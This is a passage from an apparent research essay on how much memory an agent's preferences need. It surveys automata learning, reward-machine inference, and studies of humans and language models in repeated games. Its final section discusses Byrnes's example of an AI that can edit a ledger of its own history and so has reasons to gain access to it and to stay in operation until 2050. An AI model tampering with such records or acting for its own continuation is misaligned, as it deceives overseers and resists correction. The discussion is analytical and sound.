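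Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help in the worst case. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial*, showed that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee an automaton whose size is at most the square, the cube, or any other fixed power of the smallest possible size. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthened this result. For a record of size *n*, getting within a factor of about *n* of the smallest size is easy, but getting within a factor of *n*^(1−*ε*) is NP-hard for any constant *ε* above zero. A fast algorithm therefore can't guarantee a much better result than memorizing the record.

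In small cases, one can often find the minimum memory size in practice. One can write the question of whether any machine with *k* memory states fits the record as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to make such formulas true. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) starts with *k* = 1 and raises it until a solution exists. If the solver shows that no machine with two memory states fits the record, the agent needs at least three. This method gives the right bound even for the five histories in a circle, but it doesn't scale to large problems.

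### Learning by queries

In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that the problem becomes much easier if the learner can ask questions. In a membership query, the learner asks what the machine does after a particular sequence of inputs. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed model is correct and, if not, asks for a sequence on which the model fails.

For the agent that presses the button when the previous signal was red, a version of Angluin's algorithm proceeds like this:

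1. The learner tries each signal at the start of a run. The agent presses the button for neither.
2. The learner tries each signal after one green and after one red. After green, the agent behaves as it did at the start. After red, it presses the button whichever signal comes next.
3. The behavior after red matches no memory state found so far, so the learner adds a second one.
4. The learner extends the new history by one signal. Red–red matches red, and red–green matches the start. Every extension now leads to a known memory state.
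5. The learner proposes a model with two memory states and makes an equivalence query. The answer is that the model is correct.

| History | If the next signal is red | If the next signal is green | Memory state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No press | No press | 1 |
| Red | Press | Press | 2 |
| Green | No press | No press | 1 |
| Red, red | Press | Press | 2 |
| Red, green | No press | No press | 1 |

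The algorithm also checks that histories with the same row still match after one more signal. This check matters when the learner has found several histories for one memory state.

The learner would take longer to model the robot with the fish. The robot doesn't feed the fish at the first or second bell, so the learner would initially propose a model with one memory state, in which the robot never feeds the fish. The equivalence query would return a counterexample of three bells. The learner would then compare histories over longer continuations and find three memory states.

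*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound on the number of queries on the order of *σ*² + *σmn*², where *σ* is the number of inputs, *n* the number of memory states and *m* the maximum length of a counterexample. This is far below the exponential number of tests that conformance testing needs, but only because the algorithm assumes that someone can answer equivalence queries. Nobody can do that for a real agent. Testers approximate the answers with conformance tests, which brings back the assumption about extra states. Rens and colleagues instead have their agent act at random until it finds a counterexample, which gives no guarantee against a combination lock.

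*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021) introduced the L# algorithm, which is particularly suitable for finding lower bounds. The algorithm establishes that pairs of histories are "apart", meaning that some continuation separates them. An observer who runs out of time therefore still has a valid lower bound.

### Inferring reward machines from rewards

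Researchers in reinforcement learning use similar methods to infer reward machines. Xu and colleagues consider an agent that has to learn both how to act and how its rewards depend on the past:

1. Begin with a guess at the reward machine.
2. Train the agent with the guess as its memory, and record the rewards it receives.
3. If the rewards in an episode contradict the guess, save that episode as a counterexample.
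4. Find the smallest reward machine consistent with all the counterexamples, and return to step 2.

They proved that this process converges to the correct rewards with probability 1 if episodes are long enough. Choosing the smallest machine is essential because a larger one could memorize the counterexamples.

The method requires a person to specify which events the machine can read. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, remove this requirement by looking for reward conflicts, where the same action leads from the same state to the same next state but earns different rewards. A single memory state can't account for a conflict, so they start with two and add one at a time until they resolve every conflict.

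Random variation in rewards can also look like a conflict. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an agent mines ore and sells it at fluctuating prices. If the same sequence of events earns a reward of 0.95 in one episode and 1 in another, no ordinary reward machine fits both. If the episodes differ in some irrelevant detail, a machine can fit them by storing that detail, but the machine then grows with every new price.

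Corazza and colleagues handled noisy rewards by giving each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed reward. An observed reward is then consistent with the machine if it lies within a certain margin of that distribution's average. The observer has to know the margin in advance, and the noise must be small enough not to hide a real difference between two averages. Otherwise the method can merge memory states that should be separate.

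All these methods use the rewards, so they measure the memory that a designer's reward function requires. This may differ from the memory that the trained agent's preferences require. For example, a robot that earned rewards for bringing coffee to the office might have learned only to go to the office.

### Inferring reward machines from behavior alone

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) describes a way to infer reward machines from an expert's behavior, without observing any rewards, by searching for the machine most probable given that behavior.

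In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) collect pairs of separated histories, after which the agent chooses its actions with different probabilities in the same state. A SAT solver then finds the smallest machine that puts the two histories in each pair into different memory states. They assume that the agent maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent gives every action some probability, so with enough data the observer can also see what it does after unusual histories.

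The observer also has to assume a maximum number of memory states, *u*. In a world with *S* states, the observer then only needs to consider histories of up to *S* · *u*² steps. If the true machine and a candidate machine run side by side, there are at most *S* · *u*² combinations of a world state and the two machines' memory states, so any longer history must repeat a combination. Cutting out the loop gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. For a patrol task with 16 states and four memory states, the guarantee requires 256 steps, although six were enough in practice.

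This method still requires the observer to know which events matter. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) recover both the machine and the relevant events from the agent's choices after sequences of states in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*. The number of separated pairs grows very quickly, reaching 414 million for nine-step histories in the patrol task. In an active version of the method, the observer looks for pairs of histories that about half of the remaining candidate machines would keep apart. If the agent acts differently after the two histories, the observer can discard the machines that don't keep them apart. This version recovered the machine from fewer than 300,000 separated pairs.

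An estimate based on behavior can also be smaller than the memory the true reward function uses. In one of the 2025 examples, a robot has to stack blocks in a certain order without passing through a forbidden arrangement. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through the forbidden arrangement, it receives a small reward once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four memory states, including one for success and one for failure. In both of these, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random, and Shehab and colleagues found a machine with three memory states that explains its behavior equally well. Behavior alone therefore shows only how much memory is needed to rank the agent's options, which can be less than the amount needed to predict its rewards.

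### Copies, resets and notes

Queries require the observer to put the agent back at the start and try a different sequence. This rarely works with people, who remember the earlier trials. With an AI agent, the observer can restore a saved copy and run hundreds of copies from the same history to estimate the probability of each action. The observer can also write a history directly into the agent's input, including one the agent would never have produced. An agent may respond differently to a written history than to one it has been through, so comparing the two in a few cases is worthwhile.

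A reset only works if it restores everything that can carry information from one run to the next. For an agent built on a language model, this can include the context window (the text the model takes as input at each step), notes, files it can edit, and model weights if they change while the agent runs.

The observer has to assign each of these to the base state or to the memory. If the whole context window belongs to the base state, a model with fixed weights and no other storage never needs added memory, because the text in the window determines its action probabilities. One memory state would then be enough for every such agent, so the claim that one is enough would not rule out any behavior.

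If the context window counts as memory, the memory size is the number of groups of texts that lead to different behavior in the same base state, not the number of texts the window could hold. If an agent has a thousand pages of logs in its context but acts only on whether it has already made a delivery, two memory states are enough.

A file that an agent uses can be classified as memory or as part of the base state. Suppose an agent writes "coffee fetched" in a file and consults it before going to the office. The agent needs one memory state if the file counts as part of the base state, and two if it counts as memory. Either choice is defensible, because the agent uses the file to remember, but the file is also a part of the world that other people could read or change. The observer should choose before the test and use the same convention for every agent being compared. Editing the file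 during a run can at least show whether the agent relies on it or on some other record.

### Remembering for information

Even a correct estimate of an agent's memory doesn't show whether the agent uses that memory for its beliefs or its tastes, in Haskell's terms. In *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), for example, agents use reward machines only to handle worlds they can only partly observe. An observer therefore needs an experiment that separates the two uses of memory.

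Suppose both doors of a house lead to the same hallway, where an agent can go to Room A or Room B. The base state shows only that the agent is in the hallway. Copies of the agent that came in by the front door choose Room A, and those that came in by the side door choose Room B, so the agent needs at least two memory states. But a notice at the front door lists a $5 prize in Room A, and a notice at the side door lists a $6 prize in Room B, so the agent may just be going to the room it knows about.

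To find out, the observer can give every copy all the relevant information:

1. Display both notices in the hallway, whichever door the copy used. Keep them visible, so that the agent doesn't need memory to know the amounts.
2. Run copies through each door and compare their choices.
3. Swap the two amounts and repeat, to check that the agent reads the notices and believes them.

| What the agent cares about | One notice at each door | Both notices in the hallway | Both notices, amounts swapped |
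|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Front: A, side: B | B from both doors | A from both doors |
| Matching the room to the door | Front: A, side: B | Front: A, side: B | Front: A, side: B |

An agent that cares about both the prize and the door might choose Room B from either door because the extra dollar outweighs a weak preference about doors. Setting both prizes to $5 would make the test more sensitive to that preference, but an agent that matches the room to the door when the prizes are equal may just have a habit for breaking ties. If it gives up a dollar to match them, a preference is the better explanation.

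The design works only if the information is complete. Past interactions often give an AI assistant evidence about what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for brief answers, and the assistant is still giving them an hour later. The assistant may care only about satisfying the user now, and remember the request because it is the best available evidence of how to do that. To test for a preference about the past itself, the observer has to state the user's current wishes in full in every condition.

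The agent also has to believe the notices. If it trusts its own experience more, its choices will still depend on the door, and the observer could mistake distrust for a preference. Swapping the amounts detects an agent that ignores the notices entirely, but not one that only partly believes them. The observer could also make the opposite mistake, because an agent that seems not to care which door it used may have forgotten which one it was. The observer can check this by asking each copy, after it chooses a room, which door it used.

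## What studies of people and AI systems have measured

Researchers have tested limits on memory in people, animals and AI systems, and some of the limits did not hold. The studies differ in whether they measure the memory needed for an agent's preferences, the memory needed for its behavior, or the memory used by the mechanism that produces the behavior. For example, a gambler who wants only money may still have to remember which slot machine paid out yesterday, so her behavior needs more memory than her preferences do. She may also keep a diary that records far more than her behavior needs.

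### Habits in household spending

The study that comes closest to measuring preferences is Crawford's *Habits Revealed* (2010), which is about smoking. Economists' standard model of spending over time assumes that people's enjoyment of what they consume now doesn't depend on what they consumed before. Habit models drop this assumption, and Crawford worked out how to test them without assuming a particular formula for utility. The limit on memory is the number of past quarters whose consumption can affect present enjoyment.

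With a limit of one quarter, the test works like this:

1. Split the price of tobacco in each quarter into two parts: what the smoker would pay for smoking now, and the value of its effect on next quarter's enjoyment. The second part can't be positive if the habit is harmful. Nobody can observe either part, but together they must equal the market price.
2. Use these prices, adjusted for interest and impatience, to value what the household consumed. If the household was maximizing utility, no rearrangement of its consumption among the quarters would have cost less in total.
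3. For each plausible degree of impatience, use linear programming to search for a split that meets this condition. The household passes if one exists.

Crawford applied the test to a Spanish survey that ran from 1985 to 1997 and followed households for up to eight quarters. The sample contained 2,388 households that bought tobacco. Crawford tested each household separately, so their tastes could differ in any way, and compared the results with those of simulated households that spent at random.

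| Past consumption that can matter | Real households that pass | Random households that pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 points |
| Tobacco, one quarter back | 24.4% | 24.6% | −0.2 points |
| Tobacco, two quarters back | 91.3% | 79.8% | 11.5 points |
| All goods, one quarter back | 98.5% | 90.9% | 7.6 points |

Real households pass the test far more often with two quarters of tobacco memory than with none, but only slightly more often than random households given the same two quarters. With one quarter, they pass no more often than random ones. Crawford therefore recommends caution, and notes that no household can fail the test once the number of past quarters equals the number of observations.

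The failures are not very reliable either. Households may borrow at different interest rates, but the survey doesn't record those rates, so the test uses a national average. Half of the households that failed with one quarter of memory would have passed if their own rate had differed from the average by about half a percentage point.

This still tests preferences, because the past enters the utility function itself, but it doesn't count memory states. The amount of tobacco someone smoked last quarter can take infinitely many values, like the habit level in Haskell's example. Conversely, a single bit can record whether someone has ever smoked, but no window of two quarters can.

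A household whose purchases fit a habit model might still not have a preference about the past. In *Testing for Intertemporal Nonseparability*, Crawford and Polisson (2013) compared habit models with models in which people enjoy anticipating future consumption. They proved that no finite record of prices, interest rates and purchases can distinguish the two, so a smoker's purchases may reflect anticipation of next quarter's cigarettes rather than a habit formed by last quarter's.

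Behavior can also depend on the past for reasons that have little to do with what someone wants. Khaw and Zorrilla (2018), in *Deeper Habits*, asked people to buy or decline individual assets. All the relevant information was available throughout, and switching cost nothing, but their decisions still depended on earlier ones. Habit models couldn't explain this. Khaw and Zorrilla argue that people were saving mental effort by not reconsidering every time.

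This complicates the test with two notices in a hallway. An agent that gives up a dollar to match the room to the door may care about matching them, or it may want to avoid reading the notices again.

### People use fewer memory states when remembering takes effort

Banovetz and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, tested the idea that people avoid procedures with many memory states. Their subjects repeatedly chose between two options. The option a person tried first always paid 65 points. The other paid 0, 65 or 100 points, an amount that was picked at random with equal probability and then stayed the same for the whole game. After each round, the game had a 10 percent chance of ending.

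The best plan is to try the second machine immediately and return to the first only if the second pays nothing. One can write this plan and its simpler alternatives as automata in which each memory state names a machine to play:

| Procedure | Memory states |
|---|---|
| Play optimally, starting with either machine | 4 |
| Play optimally, always starting with the same machine | 3 |
| Start with either machine and stay with it | 2 |
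| Play the same machine in every game | 1 |
| Choose at random each round | 1 |

One group of 60 people had to remember what they had done and what each machine had paid. The software changed the keys for the two machines every round so that nobody could keep track by resting a finger on a key. For another group of 60, the screen showed a question mark under each machine until the person tried it, and showed its payoff from then on.

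Only 35 percent of the people who had to remember the payoffs played optimally, compared with 72 percent of those who saw them on the screen. Choices looked random for 42 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. The groups should have played alike if the number of memory states had no influence on people's choice of procedure. Among optimal players who had understood the instructions well, 75 percent of those who had to remember the payoffs always started with the same machine, which saves a memory state without lowering the payoff. With the payoffs on the screen, 79 percent did not always do so.

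Banovetz and Oprea also checked whether the task had simply become harder. They gave another group a second memory task, which nearly doubled the time people took to decide. The mix of procedures hardly changed, although more people behaved in ways that fit none of them. A further 61 people played ten games with the payoffs displayed and then ten without. When the display disappeared, 38 percent moved to a procedure with fewer states, compared with 7 percent in the second half among the group that kept the display.

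This is good evidence that memory states matter to people, but it concerns the memory their behavior uses. Everyone was playing for points and the screen showed the running total, so a preference for more points needs only one memory state, whether a person follows the four-state procedure or chooses at random. An observer who measured people's preferences by the number of states in their procedures would wrongly conclude that the display had changed what people wanted.

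The number of memory states also depends on what the base state includes. When the payoffs are on the screen, a person can play optimally without memory by trying any machine that still has a question mark and otherwise choosing the higher number. So if the display is part of the base state, the procedure that Banovetz and Oprea classify as the most complex has a single memory state.

States also differ in how burdensome people find them. In *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea paid people to carry out rules and then asked how much they would pay to avoid doing it again. Banovetz and Oprea report that two of these rules were automata with identical structures, but one used its states mainly to count how often something had happened, while the other gave different instructions in each state. People would pay less to avoid the counting rule, and the difference was equivalent to about two states.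 A counter also has a short description for its size, so people's dislike of complexity seems to depend at least partly on description length.

### Predicting choices with very small networks

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, estimated memory without using a list of procedures. A recurrent neural network has units that each hold one number, which the network carries from one step to the next and updates as events occur. They trained networks to predict an individual's next choice from that individual's earlier choices and rewards, and looked for the point at which adding units stopped improving the predictions. They call the number of units at that point the dimensionality of behavior, meaning the smallest number of functions of the past needed to predict future behavior as well as possible.

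The animals chose between two actions whose chances of reward changed without warning. Networks with two units best predicted the choices of two monkeys, and they predicted the choices of four rats about as well as any larger network did. Four units worked best for 17 mice in a more complicated task. These networks also predicted choices more accurately than over 30 standard models of learning. The people in the study did tasks with more options, and predicting their choices took between 5 and 20 units.

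The method could have failed to find a small number of variables, and it worked on simulated agents whose true number was known. However, it needs a lot of data. In some cases predictions got worse with more units, which suggests that there was too little data to train the larger networks, so the true number of variables may be higher. Because each person made only 150 to 200 choices, Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained small networks to imitate its predictions for each person.

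A unit can also represent many memory states, because one number with enough decimal places can store a whole history, for example by adding a digit for each choice. The networks can't fully exploit this, but two units can still distinguish far more than two histories. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether an animal would meet a limit of, say, ten memory states.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, found that the standard learning model limits memory too tightly. They studied 862 people who chose among four options with drifting payoffs. The best version of the standard model, which stores a running value for each option and the last choice, predicted 60.6 percent of the choices of people it had not been fitted to. A recurrent network with a flexible memory predicted 68.3 percent, and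 guessing would have predicted 25 percent.

Eckstein and colleagues tested whether the standard model failed because its memory held too little or because it updated that memory badly. They kept the same memory and let neural networks learn whatever update rule worked best. Accuracy rose only to 60.8 percent, so the problem was what the memory could hold. This is consistent with the work on tiny networks, because each of their units can store any useful summary of the past, while the standard model has to store one value per option. A limit on memory can fail because of what it allows the memory to contain as well as how large the memory can be.

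Ji-An and colleagues also examined an AI agent, a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to earn rewards in one of the animal tasks. It behaved much like an ideal statistical learner that keeps track of a single number. But when two different histories left the agent with the same preference between its actions, the same next event could change that preference in different ways. The agent therefore retained more of the past than the ideal learner would. Because its training rewarded only outcomes, the most likely explanation is imperfect inference rather than a preference for certain histories.

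### Language models in repeated games

Most of the comparable work on language models uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), two players each earn 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the game has an 80 percent chance of continuing.

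In experiments between March and June 2026, 180 people each played seven such games against a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos fitted six small automata to the model's play, allowing for occasional errors. Always cooperate and always defect need one memory state each. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, need two each. The other two automata need at most three.

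Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy in every condition. Its estimated share was 64.2 percent when players could not chat, 47.3 percent when they could chat once before the game, and 90.3 percent when they could chat before every round. Grim trigger's share was 42.9 percent when players could chat once before the game.

The results do not establish that GPT-5.2 needs only two memory states. Games lasted five rounds on average, which gives little opportunity to detect a longer memory, and the list of candidates contained no large automata. Many games also could not distinguish between strategies. If both players cooperate in every round, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation produce identical records. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the variation in the AI's estimated strategy to the histories it faced, not to any change in the AI.

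An opponent that defects on purpose would help tell strategies apart. One of the opponents in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), called Prober, cooperates, defects and cooperates again to test how the other player reacts. After this opening, a player using always cooperate continues to cooperate, one using tit-for-tat defects once, and one using grim trigger defects in every later round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also uses fixed opponents, so that every model faces the same strategies. In that study, cooperation differed between providers and between generations of models, so later models may not play as GPT-5.2 did.

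Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds of a game a model could see. They tested seven open models, including Mistral-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B. None of the seven was among the strongest models of 2026. Copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds, with instructions to aim for a high long-run total reward. The prompt showed the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds.

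In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game that Liu and colleagues tested, cooperation declined as the prompt showed more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time with two rounds visible and 20.6 percent with eighty. Longer prompts alone might have caused the decline, so Liu and colleagues also kept the length fixed and replaced the visible history with an invented record of cooperation, which largely restored cooperation. A model whose choice depended only on the last two rounds would have behaved the same whether it saw two rounds or eighty, so a two-round window is too short to account for these models' behavior.

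In the other 10 combinations, models cooperated at least 95 percent of the time, regardless of the length of the history. This doesn't show that they ignored the history, because two copies that nearly always cooperate create a record with almost nothing to react to.

How the models reasoned also affected their cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one of the games. With eighty rounds visible, its cooperation rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points across all four games. When models answered without reasoning step by step, the decline in cooperation was often smaller. So a fixed taste for retaliation doesn't fully explain the effect of history, though these experiments don't rule out such a taste.

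### Remembering in order to predict

A model that defects after a betrayal may want to punish the other player, or it may expect another betrayal. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied rock-paper-scissors, a game in which prediction is clearly useful. People and language models played games of 300 rounds, each against one of 15 simple programs whose patterns a player could learn to exploit. The 411 people made about 129,000 choices in total. Each language model played every program 20 times, making 90,000 choices.

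Wang and colleagues then searched for short programs that predicted each player's moves. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The search rewarded accuracy and penalized complicated code. They chose the simplest program whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best. This is close to a limit on description length, except that it measures how hard the code is to understand instead of counting bits.

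Simple programs might have predicted poorly, but the best ones that the search found did at least as well as a recurrent network with a flexible memory. The chosen programs differed mainly in what they remembered about the opponent:

| Player | Record of the opponent's moves | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it makes each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | How often each move follows each previous move | 9 |
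| GPT 5.1 | A table with one more dimension | 27 |

Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 also won more often than people did. All of these models date from 2025. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played no better than chance in a similar game in an earlier study, so such results can go out of date quickly.

A win was worth 3 points in every round, whatever had happened before, so the programs with larger tables don't indicate preferences that depend more on history. The players used their records to forecast the next move, which in Haskell's terms makes this memory part of their beliefs. The models may not use the same memory as the programs. Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about the mechanism and suggest checking them against what happens inside the models.

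*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B represents its opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt shows the model only the ten most recent rounds. This limit is loose when measured in memory states, because each round has four possible outcomes and ten rounds can therefore produce 1,048,576 different records.

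None of these studies measured the memory size of a language model's preferences. The closest is the experiment in which Liu and colleagues replaced the history a model could see and recorded the effect on its choices. But an invented record of cooperation also gives the model a reason to expect more cooperation.

A small change would remove that reason. The experimenter could tell the model that this is the last round and that the other player is a program that will cooperate no matter what, and vary only the record of earlier rounds. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, defecting earns 37 points and cooperating earns 30. A model that treated the instructions as true and chose only to maximize its points would defect after every record. If the model instead cooperated after a friendly record and defected after a hostile one, it would give up seven points in the first case because of earlier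 rounds that could no longer affect its score. That would be evidence of a preference about the past, unless the model was merely following a habit of returning favors, as Khaw and Zorrilla's subjects may have followed their earlier decisions to save effort.

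## Preferences that a small limit misclassifies

We can test a limit on memory by applying it to agents whose classifications seem obvious in advance. Even with very simple agents, the limit mistakes some preferences about states for preferences about histories, and vice versa.

### Trading in circles

If the observer may use per-step rewards, a robot that twitches at every step needs only one memory state, so it stays within any limit. Yet hardly anyone would say this robot cares how the world turns out.

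An agent that trades in circles is a more awkward case, because it is the textbook example of incoherent preferences. Suppose a trader always holds one piece of fruit. It prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries and apples to bananas, and it will pay a cent to swap its fruit for one it prefers. Starting with an apple, it swaps for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple. It is now back where it started but three cents poorer, and its partner can offer the same trades again.

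If each of these swaps earns the trader a reward of 1 and nothing else matters to it, swapping at every opportunity is optimal. The reward depends only on the fruit in hand and the current action, so the memory size is 1. The observer can't exclude this trader by lowering the limit.

A final-state utility does better, at least when the base state records only the fruit. Suppose the trader can either keep its fruit or make the next swap in the circle. If it has an apple before its last move, it swaps it for a cherry, so a cherry must be at least as good as an apple. Its last moves from the other two fruits show that a banana is at least as good as a cherry, and an apple at least as good as a banana. All three therefore have the same value, and no non-trivial final-state utility explains the policy. The observer needs to see the last move from all three fruits, because a single run of ten swaps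 that starts with an apple ends with a cherry, which fits a trader that wants to finish with a cherry and doesn't care how many swaps it takes.

Adding money to the base state makes the trader's losses visible, but on its own it weakens the case against the trader. Each swap costs a cent, so if nothing else affects the balance, the balance records how many swaps the trader has made. A utility that rises as the final balance falls therefore makes every swap strictly optimal, with one memory state. It also meets the stronger requirement that the agent have strict preferences after departing from its policy.

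To exclude this explanation, the observer has to assume that the trader prefers more money to less when it holds the same fruit. The last moves at three different balances then lead to a contradiction:

1. With an apple and 10 cents, the trader swaps, so *u*(cherry, 9) ≥ *u*(apple, 10).
2. With a cherry and 9 cents, it swaps, so *u*(banana, 8) ≥ *u*(cherry, 9).
3. With a banana and 8 cents, it swaps, so *u*(apple, 7) ≥ *u*(banana, 8).

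Together these give *u*(apple, 7) ≥ *u*(apple, 10), which contradicts the assumption that utility rises with money. This is the usual money-pump argument, which depends on that assumption and doesn't use the limit on memory. As Shah pointed out, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't require utility to rise with wealth.

Some people also have good reasons to pay to end up where they started. AI Impacts gave the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. If she wants to see Paris once, and the base state records only where she is, her preference needs two memory states, one for before she has been there and one for after. A limit of one memory state would exclude her and admit the fruit trader with its per-step reward. An observer could tell them apart by offering each another round, since she would turn down a second ticket and the trader would keep swapping.

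### Promises and prices

The limit also excludes agents that seem thoroughly purposeful. Suppose a robot sometimes promises people to phone them by the end of the day, and its utility falls by 1 for each promise it breaks. The base state doesn't record promises or calls, so the memory has to record who is still waiting for a call. With 20 people, that takes 2^20, or 1,048,576, memory states, as many as it takes to record which of 20 rooms an agent has visited.

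With a limit of 100 memory states, the robot would pass if it dealt with six people, which takes 64 states, and fail if it dealt with seven, which takes 128. It would fail only because it had more promises, each of which depends on the past in the same way. If a promise counts as a past event and the robot should therefore fail, it should also fail when it deals with only one person.

One remedy is to measure the parts of a preference separately. The robot's utility is a sum of 20 terms, and a separate two-state automaton can track each of them, as in the construction by Brafman and colleagues. A limit on the size of the largest part would admit the robot no matter how many people it dealt with. But the limit would still admit the deviation flag, which is a single part with two states.

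A stamp collector presents the opposite problem. Suppose the base state shows which of 1,000 stamps the collector holds, and the collector's only aim is to end the day with the best stamp available. The collector's ranking of the stamps follows no pattern. There are 1,000! possible rankings, so most take about 8,500 bits to write down. The preference needs only one memory state because it never distinguishes two histories that end with the same stamp, but a limit of 1,000 bits on description length would exclude it.

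A limit on memory size classifies the collector's preference correctly, since that preference is state-based by definition. A limit on description length tests whether a preference is simple, rather than whether it concerns states or histories. It would be a poor test for an agent with tastes as detailed and irregular as a person's.

| Agent | Does it care about outcomes? | Memory states | Description |
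|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that twitches at every step | No | 1, with per-step reward | One line |
| Fruit trader | No | 1, with per-step reward | One line |
| Tourist who wants to see Paris once | Yes, including a past one | 2 | One line |
| Robot with promises to 20 people | Yes | 1,048,576 | One line and a list of names |
| Stamp collector | Yes | 1 | About 8,500 bits |

Applying both limits together doesn't help, because the twitching robot and the fruit trader pass both.

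### Less memory, more dependence on order

A limit on memory is a sound test only if an agent with less memory depends less on the past. But its choices can depend more on the past, for example on the order in which it saw the options. An internal study by American Airlines found that travel agents in the early 1980s booked the first flight listed on their screens 53 percent of the time. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, attributes effects like this to the effort of keeping track of many options.

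In Salant's model, a person sees options one at a time. After each one, the person either makes a choice or moves to a memory state and looks at the next option. When the list ends, the person must choose an option from it. Salant proves a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem for this setting, which says that a rule needs one memory state for each group into which it sorts the partial lists that leave the choice open.

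Suppose there are four flights, numbered from 1 (the worst) to 4 (the best). Three rules illustrate the difference:

- Someone who satisfices takes the first acceptable flight, or the last flight on the list if none is acceptable. If flights 3 and 4 are acceptable, one memory state is enough, because nothing the person has seen matters while the search continues.
- Someone who maximizes has to remember the best flight so far. This takes three memory states, because the person can stop as soon as flight 4 appears.
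- Someone who maximizes with a bias gives a bonus to the current favorite. Let the flights be worth 0, 2, 3 and 4, and suppose a new flight has to beat the favorite by more than 1.5. Two memory states are enough.

| Rule | Memory states | Choice from 3, then 4 | Choice from 4, then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfice | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximize with a bias | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Maximize | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With *n* options, maximizing takes *n* − 1 memory states, while satisficing still takes one. Salant's theorem is that every rule with fewer than *n* − 1 memory states depends on the order of the list, even for some list of just two options. The proof is short:

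1. Suppose a rule ignores order in every list of two options. If the person stopped on seeing *x* first and also on seeing *y* first, they would choose *x* from one order and *y* from the other. So at most one option can make the person stop at once.
2. Suppose two other options, *a* and *b*, led to the same memory state when they came first, and that the person prefers *a* in a choice between them. Someone in that memory state who sees *b* next, at the end of the list, then chooses *a*. But the list might have been *b* followed by *b*, which doesn't contain *a*. If the person prefers *b*, a list with *a* twice causes the same problem.
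3. Each of at least *n* − 1 options therefore needs its own memory state.

A rule that ignores order but doesn't follow a single ranking needs more than *n* − 1 states. Luce and Raiffa's diner, who orders steak only if frog's legs are on the menu, follows such a rule.

Salant also derives the rules that maximize expected utility for someone who can use only a few memory states. These rules are forms of satisficing in which the standard for an acceptable option shifts with what the person has already seen. They favor options near the start of the list and sometimes the last one. A person who prefers better flights can therefore make choices that depend heavily on the order of the list.

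Like Banovetz and Oprea's experiment, these results concern the memory needed to carry out a procedure rather than to express a preference. Someone who picks the best of 500 flights needs 499 memory states to do so, but they care only about which flight they end up on, so their preference needs only one. The procedure would also need only one if the base state listed the flights still available.

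The satisficer's choices also fit a preference with one memory state, such as one that values flights 3 and 4 equally, and flights 1 and 2 equally but less than 3 and 4. The order of the list then only breaks ties. But if an observer estimated memory from behavior, left the available flights out of the base state and set a limit of 100, they would exclude the maximizer and admit the satisficer, even though only the satisficer's choices depend on the order of events.

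### A ledger that the agent can edit

In a comment, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described an agent that cares about a history ledger on 1 January 2050. His example helps show what counting memory states leaves out.

Suppose the agent wants the ledger to show that it never lied. If the agent can edit the ledger, Byrnes counts this as a preference about a state, and the agent has reasons to gain access to the ledger and stay in operation until 2050. If nobody can edit the ledger, he counts the preference as one about trajectories, because the agent can satisfy it only by never lying.

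If the ledger is part of the base state, both preferences have a memory size of 1, although they lead to very different behavior. They differ in whether the agent can reach the same ledger by more than one route, which the number of memory states doesn't show.

An augmentation updates by a fixed rule, so the agent can't tamper with it unless the rule allows tampering. Most augmentations are therefore records that nobody can edit. By Byrnes's distinction, a preference that needs a second memory state of this kind is already partly about trajectories, and a limit above one allows such preferences.

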